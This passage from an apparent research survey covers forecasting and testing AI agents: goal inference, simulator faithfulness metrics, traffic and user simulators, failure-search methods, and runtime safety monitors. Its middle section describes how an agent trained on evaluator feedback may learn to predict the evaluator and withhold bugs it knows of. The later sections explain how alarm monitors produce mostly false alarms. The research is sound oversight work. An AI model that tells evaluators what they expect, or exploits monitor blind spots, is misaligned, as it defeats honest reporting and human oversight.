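- It gets a reward for turning left, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It gets a penalty for turning left, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For any policy, explanations like these add very little to the description of the policy itself, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person, with separate goals, biases and limits on planning, is likely to be longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any realistic account also produces another account of similar length.

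If we know that an agent is rational, we can learn more about its goal by watching it in more environments, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun when they made the wall permeable. But we can't determine an agent's goal without knowing how rational it is, even if we know its complete policy in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so their result doesn't limit forecasts of that policy. All the explanations of the policy predict the same actions until the planner changes. If a losing chess player gets help from a strong chess program, a player who wants to win will start winning, while one who wants to lose will lose more efficiently. The same issue arises when a developer gives an agent a better harness or more time to think.

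People often agree about one another's goals, which suggests they share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an algorithm would need similar assumptions built in, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

### Experiments on the agent

If we can control the agent's environment, we can create situations that are missing from the log. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) did this in several small grid worlds in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, usually with 1,000 simulated runs per test.

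In one experiment, an agent walks down a corridor with a grass or sand floor, then turns left or right to collect a reward. One agent trained only in mazes where the floor matched the side the reward was on, while another trained on all four combinations of floor and side. Both found the reward about 99% of the time in matched mazes. When the researchers moved the reward without changing the floor, the second agent still found it 99.6% of the time, but the first went to the correct side only about half the time because it had been following the floor.

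Another experiment tested memory. A tile at the start of a wide corridor showed the agent which way to turn at the end. Two agents usually turned the correct way, although one had no internal memory. That agent moved to the correct wall as soon as it saw the tile and then followed that wall. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the one with memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time, while the one without succeeded in 11% of runs with one kind of tile and 0.4% with the other.

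Observation sometimes provides no evidence about which agent is leading another. Déletang and colleagues placed a red agent and a blue agent in a corridor, where one, the leader, chose a direction at random and the other usually copied it in the same instant. The probability that blue was the leader stayed at 50% however many runs the researchers watched. When they forced red to go left and blue went right, that probability rose to 82%.

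In one experiment, an agent's performance declined away from familiar situations. The agent had trained with rewards only in the southern part of a room, and it collected them there 99% of the time. Its success rate fell to 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An average over the whole room would have hidden these differences.

When the researchers could not rerun an agent, they assumed it came from a population in which every agent prefers either red or green in both rooms. After an unknown agent took a red reward from one room, they predicted with 99% confidence that it would have taken the red one in the other room too. An agent that prefers red in the first room and green in the second would have produced the same observation and made the prediction wrong.

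These experiments avoid the limits that Bellot and colleagues derive, because the researchers no longer have to infer what the agent would do. But they still have to think of the right test. Guessing that the floor might affect the agent is easy when it is the only other thing in the maze, but guessing which feature of a hospital or a code repository matters is much harder. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the work is labour-intensive and that they don't know how to automate it.

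### Forecasts from the agent's training

Training history also provides evidence. In the ambiguous environments that Friedl and colleagues describe, the result depends on which goals the training method favours, and we can study this by training many agents.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes. Each object was a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one target object and others on two in sequence, sometimes with a distracting object present. Brown and Young then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first.

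The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training required this. When the researchers gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

To forecast these preferences from training alone, they summarise each agent with ten numbers, which together determine how much it values each colour and shape. They then simulate how training would change the numbers. Training on a red cross raises the value of both red and cross, but at different rates, and some of the effect spills over to other features. If all the numbers start at zero, the value of another object after training is proportional to

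φ′ · M · φ,

where φ lists the features of the training object, φ′ lists those of the other object, and M is a table of feature similarities that Brown and Young estimate from all the agents. With their estimates, training on a red cross gives a black cross about 69% of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25%. The forecast is that the agent will prefer the black cross.

The values predicted in this way had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the scores based on the agents' actual choices. This figure comes from the same agents that the researchers used to estimate the table. But when they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted agents with two stages better than simpler methods did. Goals from the first stage often persisted through the second, so a forecaster who looked only at the latest training would have missed them.

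The favoured features vary between studies. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line chose the yellow gem over the red line. Both groups used mazes, the same learning algorithm and similar kinds of network, so applying a forecast from one set of agents to another is risky even when they look alike. Brown and Young also tested only one network design and trained each agent just once.

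### When the agent is more capable than the forecaster

A weaker chess player can't predict every move of a much stronger one, because they could then play those moves themselves and be just as strong. But they may still be able to predict who will win. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the stronger player's 40 moves a probability of 0.3. The forecaster then gives the exact sequence a probability of 0.3⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹, but could still reasonably be 99% sure of the result.

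Outcomes can also be easier to predict because many paths lead to the same place. If the exit of an open grid is three squares up and three to the right, there are 20 shortest routes, and each takes six steps. An agent that picks one of these at random will arrive in six steps, but we have only a 5% chance of guessing its route.

These forecasts depend on knowing the agent's goal. Someone who thought the CoinRun agent's goal was to get the coin would have predicted the wrong outcome, and greater skill would only have made the agent better at reaching the end of the level. The forecasts also depend on the agent's skills carrying over to the new environment. The agent trained with rewards in the south of the room did well there but usually failed in the north.

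A correct forecast of the outcome may also leave out what a safety evaluator most needs to know. Déletang and colleagues compared two agents that had to reach a reward behind a door, which was sometimes locked. Both succeeded in at least about 98% of runs, but one picked up the key almost every time, even when the door was open. This habit is harmless in a grid world, but an agent that always acquired passwords it might need would be a serious problem.

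A capable agent may also know things that the forecaster doesn't. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the agent learns of this, it will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. A forecaster who doesn't know about the fault will still expect the agent to answer "no wind", and a simulator trained on earlier reports will probably make the same mistake. In another example, a drone and its human operator receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can work out the shapes of the objects around it.

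Friedl and colleagues show why asking an agent what it knows may not get honest answers, even if we train it with rewards for answers that human evaluators judge to be correct. Suppose an agent learns to say whether code is correct, and an engineer checks its answers. As long as the engineer is right, an agent that reports its own best judgement gives the same answers as one that predicts what the engineer will think. But when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first agent reports it and the second says that the code is fine.

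They prove that if a training method favours neither an agent that answers honestly nor one that predicts the evaluator, it may produce the second, even when every judgement in training was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will reproduce those mistakes instead of answering honestly.

The proof applies to training methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that tools for reading an agent's internal activity could provide better feedback. These tools would have to distinguish what the agent believes about the code from what it expects the engineer to believe, and a capable agent may well represent both.

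## How is the faithfulness of a simulated agent measured?

Researchers measure how closely a simulator matches the target agent on recorded runs held out of the simulator's training data. No one can check it on situations missing from every log. Researchers use several measures, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another.

### Six measures and one rare event

Suppose we have 1,000 recorded runs by a coding agent, with 100 commands in each. In 100 of the runs, the agent deletes one file it should have kept. A safety evaluator wants a simulator that reproduces this 10% rate.

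Next-action accuracy is the share of recorded steps at which the simulator picks the same action as the agent. Of the 100,000 recorded commands, 100 delete a file. Simulator A never deletes a file, so it gets those 100 wrong. It also makes 900 harmless errors, such as listing a folder when the agent opened a file. Simulator B deletes a file at random in 0.5% of steps, which causes about 500 errors. It also misses nearly all of the 100 real deletions and makes 400 harmless errors. Both simulators get about 1,000 commands wrong, so both are 99% accurate, but in rollouts A never deletes a file and B deletes one in 39% of its runs.

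Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave to each recorded action. It would expose A if A gave deletions a probability of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Smaller errors in that probability barely lower the score. With natural logarithms, a simulator that gives deletions a tenth of their true probability scores only 0.0014 per command below a perfect one. A rival that is right about deletions, but gives each recorded command a probability of 89.8% when it could have given 90%, scores 0.0022 below. Log-likelihood would therefore favour the simulator that is badly wrong about deletions.

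A simulator is calibrated if, for example, the actions it gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. If an agent deletes files in 0.1% of the steps in a log, a simulator that gives deletion a 0.1% chance at every step is calibrated on that log, even if the agent deletes files only when the disk is full. If the disk fills up more often in a new set of tasks, the simulator will predict too few deletions.

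We can compute all of these open-loop, along recorded histories. Fujikawa and colleagues also use scores on recorded histories to estimate the divergence for their Agent Behavior Map, although that divergence covers entire trajectories. To find out whether the simulator drifts, we have to run it and compare whole rollouts with whole recorded runs. For example, we can compare the distributions of chosen features, such as the length of a run or the number of edits. But these distributions can match even if the simulator produces long runs on the wrong tasks, and the comparison can't detect differences in other features.

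If one event matters most, we can compare how often it occurs in real and simulated runs. This is closest to what the evaluator wants to know, but it takes many runs. If an event happens in one run out of 1,000, even a perfect simulator has a 37% chance of never producing it in 1,000 runs.

Finally, we can train a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell real runs from simulated ones. If it does no better than guessing, the two kinds of run are hard to tell apart. Suppose the coding agent deletes a file in 10% of its runs, and a simulator matches it perfectly except that it never deletes a file. On an equal mix of real and simulated runs, even the best possible discriminator is right only 55% of the time, because deletions are the only clue. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the simulator never produces the event we care about.

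A discriminator can also succeed by detecting differences that hardly matter. In one test in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people used a dash in 1.7% of their messages and a simulated user used one in 59%. A discriminator could identify the simulator by counting dashes, but that wouldn't show whether the simulator treats a customer-service agent the way people do.

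### Simulated traffic

Driving researchers have the most developed tests of simulators. The simulated agents are mostly human drivers, with some pedestrians and cyclists, and they surround the self-driving car being tested. If the car brakes where it didn't brake in the log, a real driver behind it would have to react, but a driver replayed from the log won't. Replay therefore makes people look more aggressive than they are, as Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. Simple rule-based drivers, by contrast, give way too readily.

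Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, launched the challenge in March 2023. For each scene, entrants receive a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 road users, including the self-driving car. The test set has 44,920 scenes, or about 100 hours of traffic. The model that controls the car must be separate from the one that controls everyone else, so that new driving software could in principle replace the car's model.

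Ideally, the score would compare the distribution of simulated futures with the distribution of real ones, but each scene happened only once. It therefore measures how probable the recorded future is, judging by the 32 simulated ones. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version uses ten features:

- Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, and the angular versions of both.
- Three describe interactions: collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision.
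- Three relate to the map: distance to the road edge, leaving the road, and running a red light.

For each road user and feature, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into bins and finds the share p(x) in the same bin as a recorded value x. The score for a feature recorded at n steps is

m = exp( (1/n) × Σ_t log p(x_t) ),

and the realism score is a weighted average of these, from 0 to 1.

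The bins pool values from the whole eight seconds. Suppose a recorded car drives at 5 metres per second for four seconds and then at 10 for another four. If all 32 rollouts copy it exactly, half of the simulated speeds fall in each bin, so p is always 0.5 and the car scores 0.5 for speed. It would also score 0.5 if the rollouts had it drive at 10 first and then at 5. Montali and colleagues chose this method so that a simulator wouldn't lose points for braking a second later than the real driver. As a result, a perfect copy of the log scores less than 1, and in 2023 it scored 0.722.

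Scores from different years aren't comparable because Waymo has changed the formula. The 2023 winner, described in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.517 at the time and 0.645 on a later version of the formula. That version computes collisions and road departures more accurately, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)*. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 formula.

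Under the 2025 formula, a baseline in which every agent keeps the same speed and direction scores 0.399. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports 0.7858 for its leading model, SMART-R1. The seven other models it lists score between 0.7814 and 0.7852, so the best entries are almost tied. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives 0.833 for a copy of the log, but takes that figure from a 2024 paper, which predates the 2025 formula.

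*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher score of 0.7867. To compare models from different years, it gives every model the full traffic-light score, so the higher score doesn't show that its model beats SMART-R1. Waymo's *Challenges* says there is no formal competition in 2026, though researchers can still submit models to the leaderboards.

### Why open-loop and closed-loop rankings disagree

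The usual measure in open-loop forecasting is displacement error, the average distance between predicted and recorded positions. Montali and colleagues also calculated it for the 2023 entries, and the resulting ranking differed from the ranking by realism score.

| Model | Displacement error | Realism (later version) |
|---|---|---|
| MTR+++ | 2.1 m | 0.608 |
| Wayformer, replanning twice a second | 2.5 m | 0.575 |
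| MVTE, the winner | 3.9 m | 0.645 |
| MVTA, a simpler version of the winner | 3.9 m | 0.636 |
| Wayformer, replanning ten times a second | 6.8 m | 0.338 |

Displacement error can be a poor measure of faithfulness because it treats the recorded future as the only right answer. Suppose half of all drivers at a fork end up 10 metres to the left and half 10 metres to the right. A simulator that chooses a side at random, as the drivers do, is off by 0 metres half the time and 20 metres the other half, for an average error of 10 metres. A simulator that always drives straight into the barrier between the two roads is off by 10 metres every time, so it has the same average error.

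Using only the closest of the 32 rollouts helps, and Montali and colleagues found that models with a lower error by that measure tended to be more realistic. But picking the closest rollout separately for each car may combine paths that never occurred together. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes a joint version of the measure, which evaluates all road users in a scene together.

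Drift is another reason. The two Wayformer rows come from the same kind of model, trained open-loop. The more often it replans, the more often it takes its own simulated positions as input. Going from two plans a second to ten cut its collision score from 0.87 to 0.45. Only the winning team trained its model closed-loop.

Training on displacement error doesn't make a simulator more realistic either. When Ahmadi and colleagues used it to fine-tune an existing simulator, the realism score stayed at about 0.780. Training on a version of the realism score raised it to 0.783, while the error for the closest rollout rose slightly, from 1.30 to 1.32 metres.

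### Does a realistic simulator give the right answer about safety?

A simulator can score well for realism and still crash far too often. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies mainly by having copies of one policy drive among one another, with as little as 30 minutes of human driving as a guide. They compared these policies with an imitation model trained on the full Waymo training set. A model of the same type scores 0.7846 for realism in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, almost as high as the leading model. But when Cornelisse and colleagues let each model control all the road users, the collision rate was 6.1% for the imitation model and 0.2% for the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data.

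Real drivers very rarely collide within a nine-second scene, so an engineer who assumed they collide as often as the imitation model does would greatly overestimate the danger. Collisions are only one feature in the realism score, and good results on the other features can offset a poor result on collisions.

Errors can also grow within a rollout. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*, about 17% of recorded road users were off the road after eight seconds, and the rate among simulated road users was 1.3 to 1.9 times as high.

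A low collision rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic, since cars that never move also never collide. The realism score also sometimes penalises a simulator for driving safely. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise made a real car appear to hit the edge of the road. A simulator that avoided the edge lost points for not reproducing the apparent collision. A manual review found such cases in about 6% of scenes.

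The official score covers only the road users that the benchmark selects, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026). The paper adds a test that covers every moving road user in the scene.

Leading simulators are now trained on the realism score or something close to it, so a high score is weaker evidence that they are faithful in ways the score doesn't measure. Ahmadi and colleagues, who train their own model this way, warn that scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is flawed, not because simulators are nearly perfect.

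For safety, the most serious limitation is probably that entrants also control the self-driving car. The challenge therefore doesn't test how the simulated drivers would react to driving software their designers have never seen, although that is the simulator's purpose. Montali and colleagues suggest adding such a test. They also note that some entrants filtered out futures with collisions, which could hide crashes that the car itself caused.

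The recordings contain few dangerous moments. Du (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, argues that learned traffic stays close to its training data and so rarely puts the car in difficult situations. Du instead adjusts simulated drivers until they create such situations. This can expose a weakness in the driving software, but we can't learn from it how often the weakness would matter on the road.

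A high realism score is therefore good evidence that simulated traffic resembles ordinary traffic over eight seconds. To show that safety conclusions from simulation hold on the road, a developer would have to test several versions of the driving software in both settings and check that the rates of collisions and near misses agree.

### Simulated users

Developers of language-model agents face a similar problem when another language model plays the user. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. A language model with written instructions normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and kept GPT-5.2 as the agent.

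People wrote much less than GPT-4o. Of their messages, 29% were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% contained polite phrases, compared with 49%. When the agent asked one person for a name and postcode, the person gave only those. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and added that it didn't remember its order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

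The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users. It did better with most general-purpose language models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. It did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people, but the paper attributes this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

Errors can also cancel out in an average. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. It defined difficulty by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five attempts with a GPT-4o user, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With people in the United States, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages differed by only 4.8 percentage points, but the gap at each level averaged 15.1 points. With people, the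 agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% group. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent's simulated success rate across all the shop tasks was about 68%.

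The choice of simulated user also affects the agent's measured success rate. With the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 shop tasks, success ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulated user could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

The simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real users was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups' success rates differed by 19 points, although only 22 people of that age spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded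 43% to 46% of the time with young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

A simulator can produce the right success rate without behaving like a person, and the reverse is also true. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures the gap in success rates much as Seshadri and colleagues do. GPT-4o had the smallest gap of the 16 simulators in the main table, 9.6 points, which is close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. But it scored 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, where people scored 87.4. GPT-5.1 was the closest to people in how it reacted to errors, but its gap in success rates was 17.2 points. On an index that combines these measures, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7, but the separate scores are more useful to an evaluator who needs one particular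 property.

More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users, except within the GPT family. Instructing GPT-5-mini to act more like a person, by revealing information gradually, varying its tone and getting frustrated after errors, didn't work either. The model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The test covered only one such prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still help.

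One difficulty is that transcripts leave out most of what people are thinking. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 25 pairs of people reproduce a route on a map together and explain each action. These explanations helped language models predict what people would do next, but the models had trouble inferring the explanations.

Users and τ-bench's program often disagree about whether a task succeeded. In the study with 451 people, users considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that it passed. Users can't see the database, so they aren't always right, but a simulator that matches the program's success rate may still mispredict how satisfied customers will be.

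### What a validation report should contain

The failures above suggest what the developers of a simulator should publish alongside it:

- The exact measure, including its version, and whether they trained or tuned the simulator on it. They should also disclose any selection of rollouts. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* reports a realism score of 0.7145, for instance, and states that this involved choosing the best of 128 candidates.
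- How they ran the test. A reader needs to know whether it was open-loop or closed-loop, how often the simulator replanned, and what controlled the other agents.
- Scores for a trivial baseline and for real data. A gap of 9.6 points in success rates is easier to interpret if we know that two groups of people differ by 8.1.
- The rates of the events that matter, broken down by type of situation, with the number of runs. If an event never occurs in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1%.
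- Separate results for behaviour, outcomes and users' ratings, even if there is also an overall index.
- Who or what supplied the comparison data. For simulated users, this includes people's language, age and experience, and whether they had a real problem to solve or were playing a part.
- A check against the real thing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same. The people in this check shouldn't be the ones whose conversations the developers used to improve the simulator.
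- The systems and situations in which nobody has checked the simulator, such as new driving software or a customer-service agent that makes different mistakes.

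## Can a model of an agent find or forecast its failures?

A model can help testers find an agent's failures without reproducing everything the agent does. If it estimates the probability of failure in a given situation, testers can use the estimates to choose which situations to try. Its mistakes do little harm at this stage because the testers then run the real agent. Forecasts are harder to use once the agent is deployed, because a false alarm can interrupt useful work and a missed failure can do harm.

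### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

Random testing is slow when failures are rare. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, we need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A predictor could narrow the search, but training one usually requires collecting many failures first.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed the scarcity of failures by using records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed far more often. They trained a network on these records to estimate the probability of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. Collecting the records required no extra runs, because the developers had to train the agent anyway.

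In one task, an agent drove a simulated car, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The starting situation was the shape of the track. In the other, an agent had to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and the starting situation was the humanoid's pose. To find a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the final agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. The table gives medians for five agents per task.

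| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Even 300,000 random runs, more than the humanoid agent's whole training, would have had a 7% chance of finding no failure at all.

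A simpler method is to rerun the situations in which the agent failed during training. On the humanoid task, this needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. For one of the five agents, none of the old situations still caused a failure, and the researchers had to go back to random testing. That agent had presumably learned to handle those particular poses but not every similar one.

The predictor works only if the weaker and stronger versions fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product,

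f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g(x) measures how difficult situation x is and h(θ) measures how prone version θ is to failure. The early versions supply plenty of failures from which to learn g. It is hard to learn h for the final agent, which rarely fails, but the search doesn't need it. Multiplying every situation's score by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged.

Suppose an early driver crashes on 10% of tracks with hairpin bends and 1% of other tracks, while the final driver crashes on 0.1% and 0.01%. A predictor trained on the early driver's runs correctly directs testers to the hairpins. But if the final driver has mastered hairpins and now crashes only on long straights, where it goes faster than the early driver did, the predictor directs them to the wrong tracks. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not be enough in this case. The assumption that early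 and final agents fail in similar situations held well enough for the agents they tested, but each predictor learned from the same training process that produced the final agent. The assumption could fail with a new training method or harness.

Finding a failure doesn't tell us how often failures happen, because the testers deliberately picked a difficult situation. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues choose situations less strictly and correct for the choice with importance sampling. They draw situations at random and test each situation x with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability that the agent fails in x. Each failure then counts as Z/√f(x) failures, where Z is the average of √f over random situations.

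Suppose 10% of tracks have hairpins, and the agent crashes on 1% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Its true crash rate is 0.109%. If the predictor outputs these exact probabilities, tracks with hairpins are selected for testing with probability 0.1 and the others with probability 0.01, so 53% of the tests use hairpins. Crashes become about five times as common as in random testing. Since Z is 0.019, each crash on a hairpin track counts as 0.19 and each crash elsewhere as 1.9, so the expected average equals the true crash rate of 0.109%.

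The estimate is right on average even with a poor predictor, as long as the predictor never gives a probability of zero to a situation where the agent can fail. But if it badly underestimates the risk in some of these situations, the method will rarely test them, and the estimate will usually be too low. In the experiments, the method needed 750 driving runs for a 95% chance of coming within a factor of three of the true rate, compared with 11,000 for random testing. On the humanoid task, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. Also running random tests protects against a bad predictor and at most doubles the amount of testing.

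Uesato and colleagues also used these estimates to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing could not rank 36 of the versions because they never failed in it. Testing guided by the estimates led them to a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Picking the last version wouldn't have worked, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

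### Searching for dangerous situations

Testers can also look for dangerous situations by exploring the environment, without any model of the agent. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) does this for agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search program tries sequences of moves until it finds one that completes the level, and backs up whenever Mario dies. The points on the successful route where it had to back up are called boundary states, because a wrong move there can make death unavoidable. The testers replay the moves up to a boundary state, hand control to the agent, and check whether Mario survives the next 40 steps.

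The three agents tested had trained for 80,000 episodes and differed in the moves available to them. In the simplest set of tests, the agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the time, and the one with the most moves failed 38%. Handing over control slightly before or after a boundary state exposed further failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

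Because the program deliberately put the agents in danger, these percentages don't measure how often the agents die in normal play. The method avoids assumptions about weaker versions, but it requires an environment where repeated failures do no harm, so it can be used in a video game but not in a hospital.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that combines search with a learned predictor of faults. Its genetic algorithm splices recorded runs together, makes small changes, and keeps the most promising results. A run is promising if its reward is low, the predictor gives it a high probability of a fault, or the agent was unsure which actions to take. Some spliced runs are impossible, so STARLA checks the spliced runs at the end by running the agent.

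The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose votes give a probability. Its input is a list of the kinds of state that occur in a run, and two states count as the same kind if the agent expects similar rewards from every action in both. The predictor's accuracy depends heavily on how many kinds there are. On Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, it was 77% accurate with four kinds, 97% with about 1,000 and 63% with 195,000.

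With 5,441 test runs on Cart-Pole, STARLA found an average of 2,367 in which the cart left its track, compared with 1,789 for random testing. On a second task, Mountain Car, it found 466 faults and random testing found 390. These gains of 32% and 19% fall to 25% and 11% if we count the 1,500 random runs that STARLA needs to start.

The savings on the driving and humanoid tasks were far larger, but Cart-Pole left much less room for improvement. Random testing already found a fault in a third of the Cart-Pole runs, so even a perfect search could only have tripled the number. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect faults to be much rarer in real applications. A guided search could then save more, but its predictor would have fewer faults to learn from. The comparison with random testing also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the predictor, since two other scores also guided the search.

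### Alarms while the agent is running

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, use a similar predictor to raise alarms during a run. Their monitor records which kinds of state have occurred so far and estimates the probability that the run will end in an accident. It raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the disagreement among the trees, reaches 50%. They tested it on 1,000 runs of each task.

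| Task | Accidents predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

On the highway task, only 47% of the alarms were correct. The paper reports a precision of 97% by the 15th step, but that figure is an average over the monitor's "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, weighted by how common each kind of run is, and 94% of the runs were safe. The researchers also let every run continue after an alarm, so their results show how early a warning can come, but not whether a driver with three steps' notice could have avoided the collision.

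Alarms become much less reliable as accidents become rarer. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a predictor is right about 99% of harmful runs and 99% of harmless ones. In a million runs, we would expect these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful runs | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. In general, if a share r of runs is harmful, and the predictor flags a share s of harmful runs and a share q of harmless ones, the share of correct alarms is

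r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × q).

The highway monitor flagged 68% of the runs that ended in a collision and 4.9% of the others. If only 1 run in 10,000 ended in a collision, about 1 alarm in 700 would be correct.

Results from a balanced test set can therefore be very misleading. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise unsafe behaviour in 1,000 completed agent runs, 497 of them unsafe. GPT-5.4 flagged 87% of the unsafe runs, and 68.5% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe runs. At the same rates, if only 1 run in 10,000 were unsafe, about 1 in 4,500 of its alarms would be correct. Newer models may well do better, but most of their alarms would still be false unless they flagged very few safe runs.

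A predictor can still be useful when 99% of its alarms are false. In the example, reviewing only the flagged runs means reading 1% of the total and finding 99 of the 100 harmful ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about one. An alarm can also trigger a minor intervention, such as asking the user to confirm a deletion. If the intervention reliably prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than about 100 times as bad as the inconvenience of intervening. When testers use the predictor to choose which situations to test, a false alarm wastes only one test run.

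Shutting the agent down at every alarm would be a poor use of the same predictor, because it would stop about 100 harmless runs for each harmful one. Applying a second predictor of the same quality to only the flagged runs would raise the share of correct alarms to about 50%. This assumes that the two predictors make independent errors, but two language models reading the same log may well make the same mistakes.

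### When the agent sees the forecast

A forecast can also be given to the agent itself, in the hope that it will choose a safer action. Predictive guardrails do this for language-model agents. A world model, usually another language model, predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the agent carries it out.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent received no forecasts. In the second, forecasts were optional, so the agent could ask for one and was free to ignore it. In the third, forecasts were compulsory, and the guardrail sent any action it judged too risky back to the agent for revision. Four language models each acted as both agent and forecaster. They did office tasks with rules about tools and private information, and household tasks in a simulator.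 The office tasks were scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Office safety: none / optional / compulsory | Office completion: none / compulsory | Household tasks completed safely: none / compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
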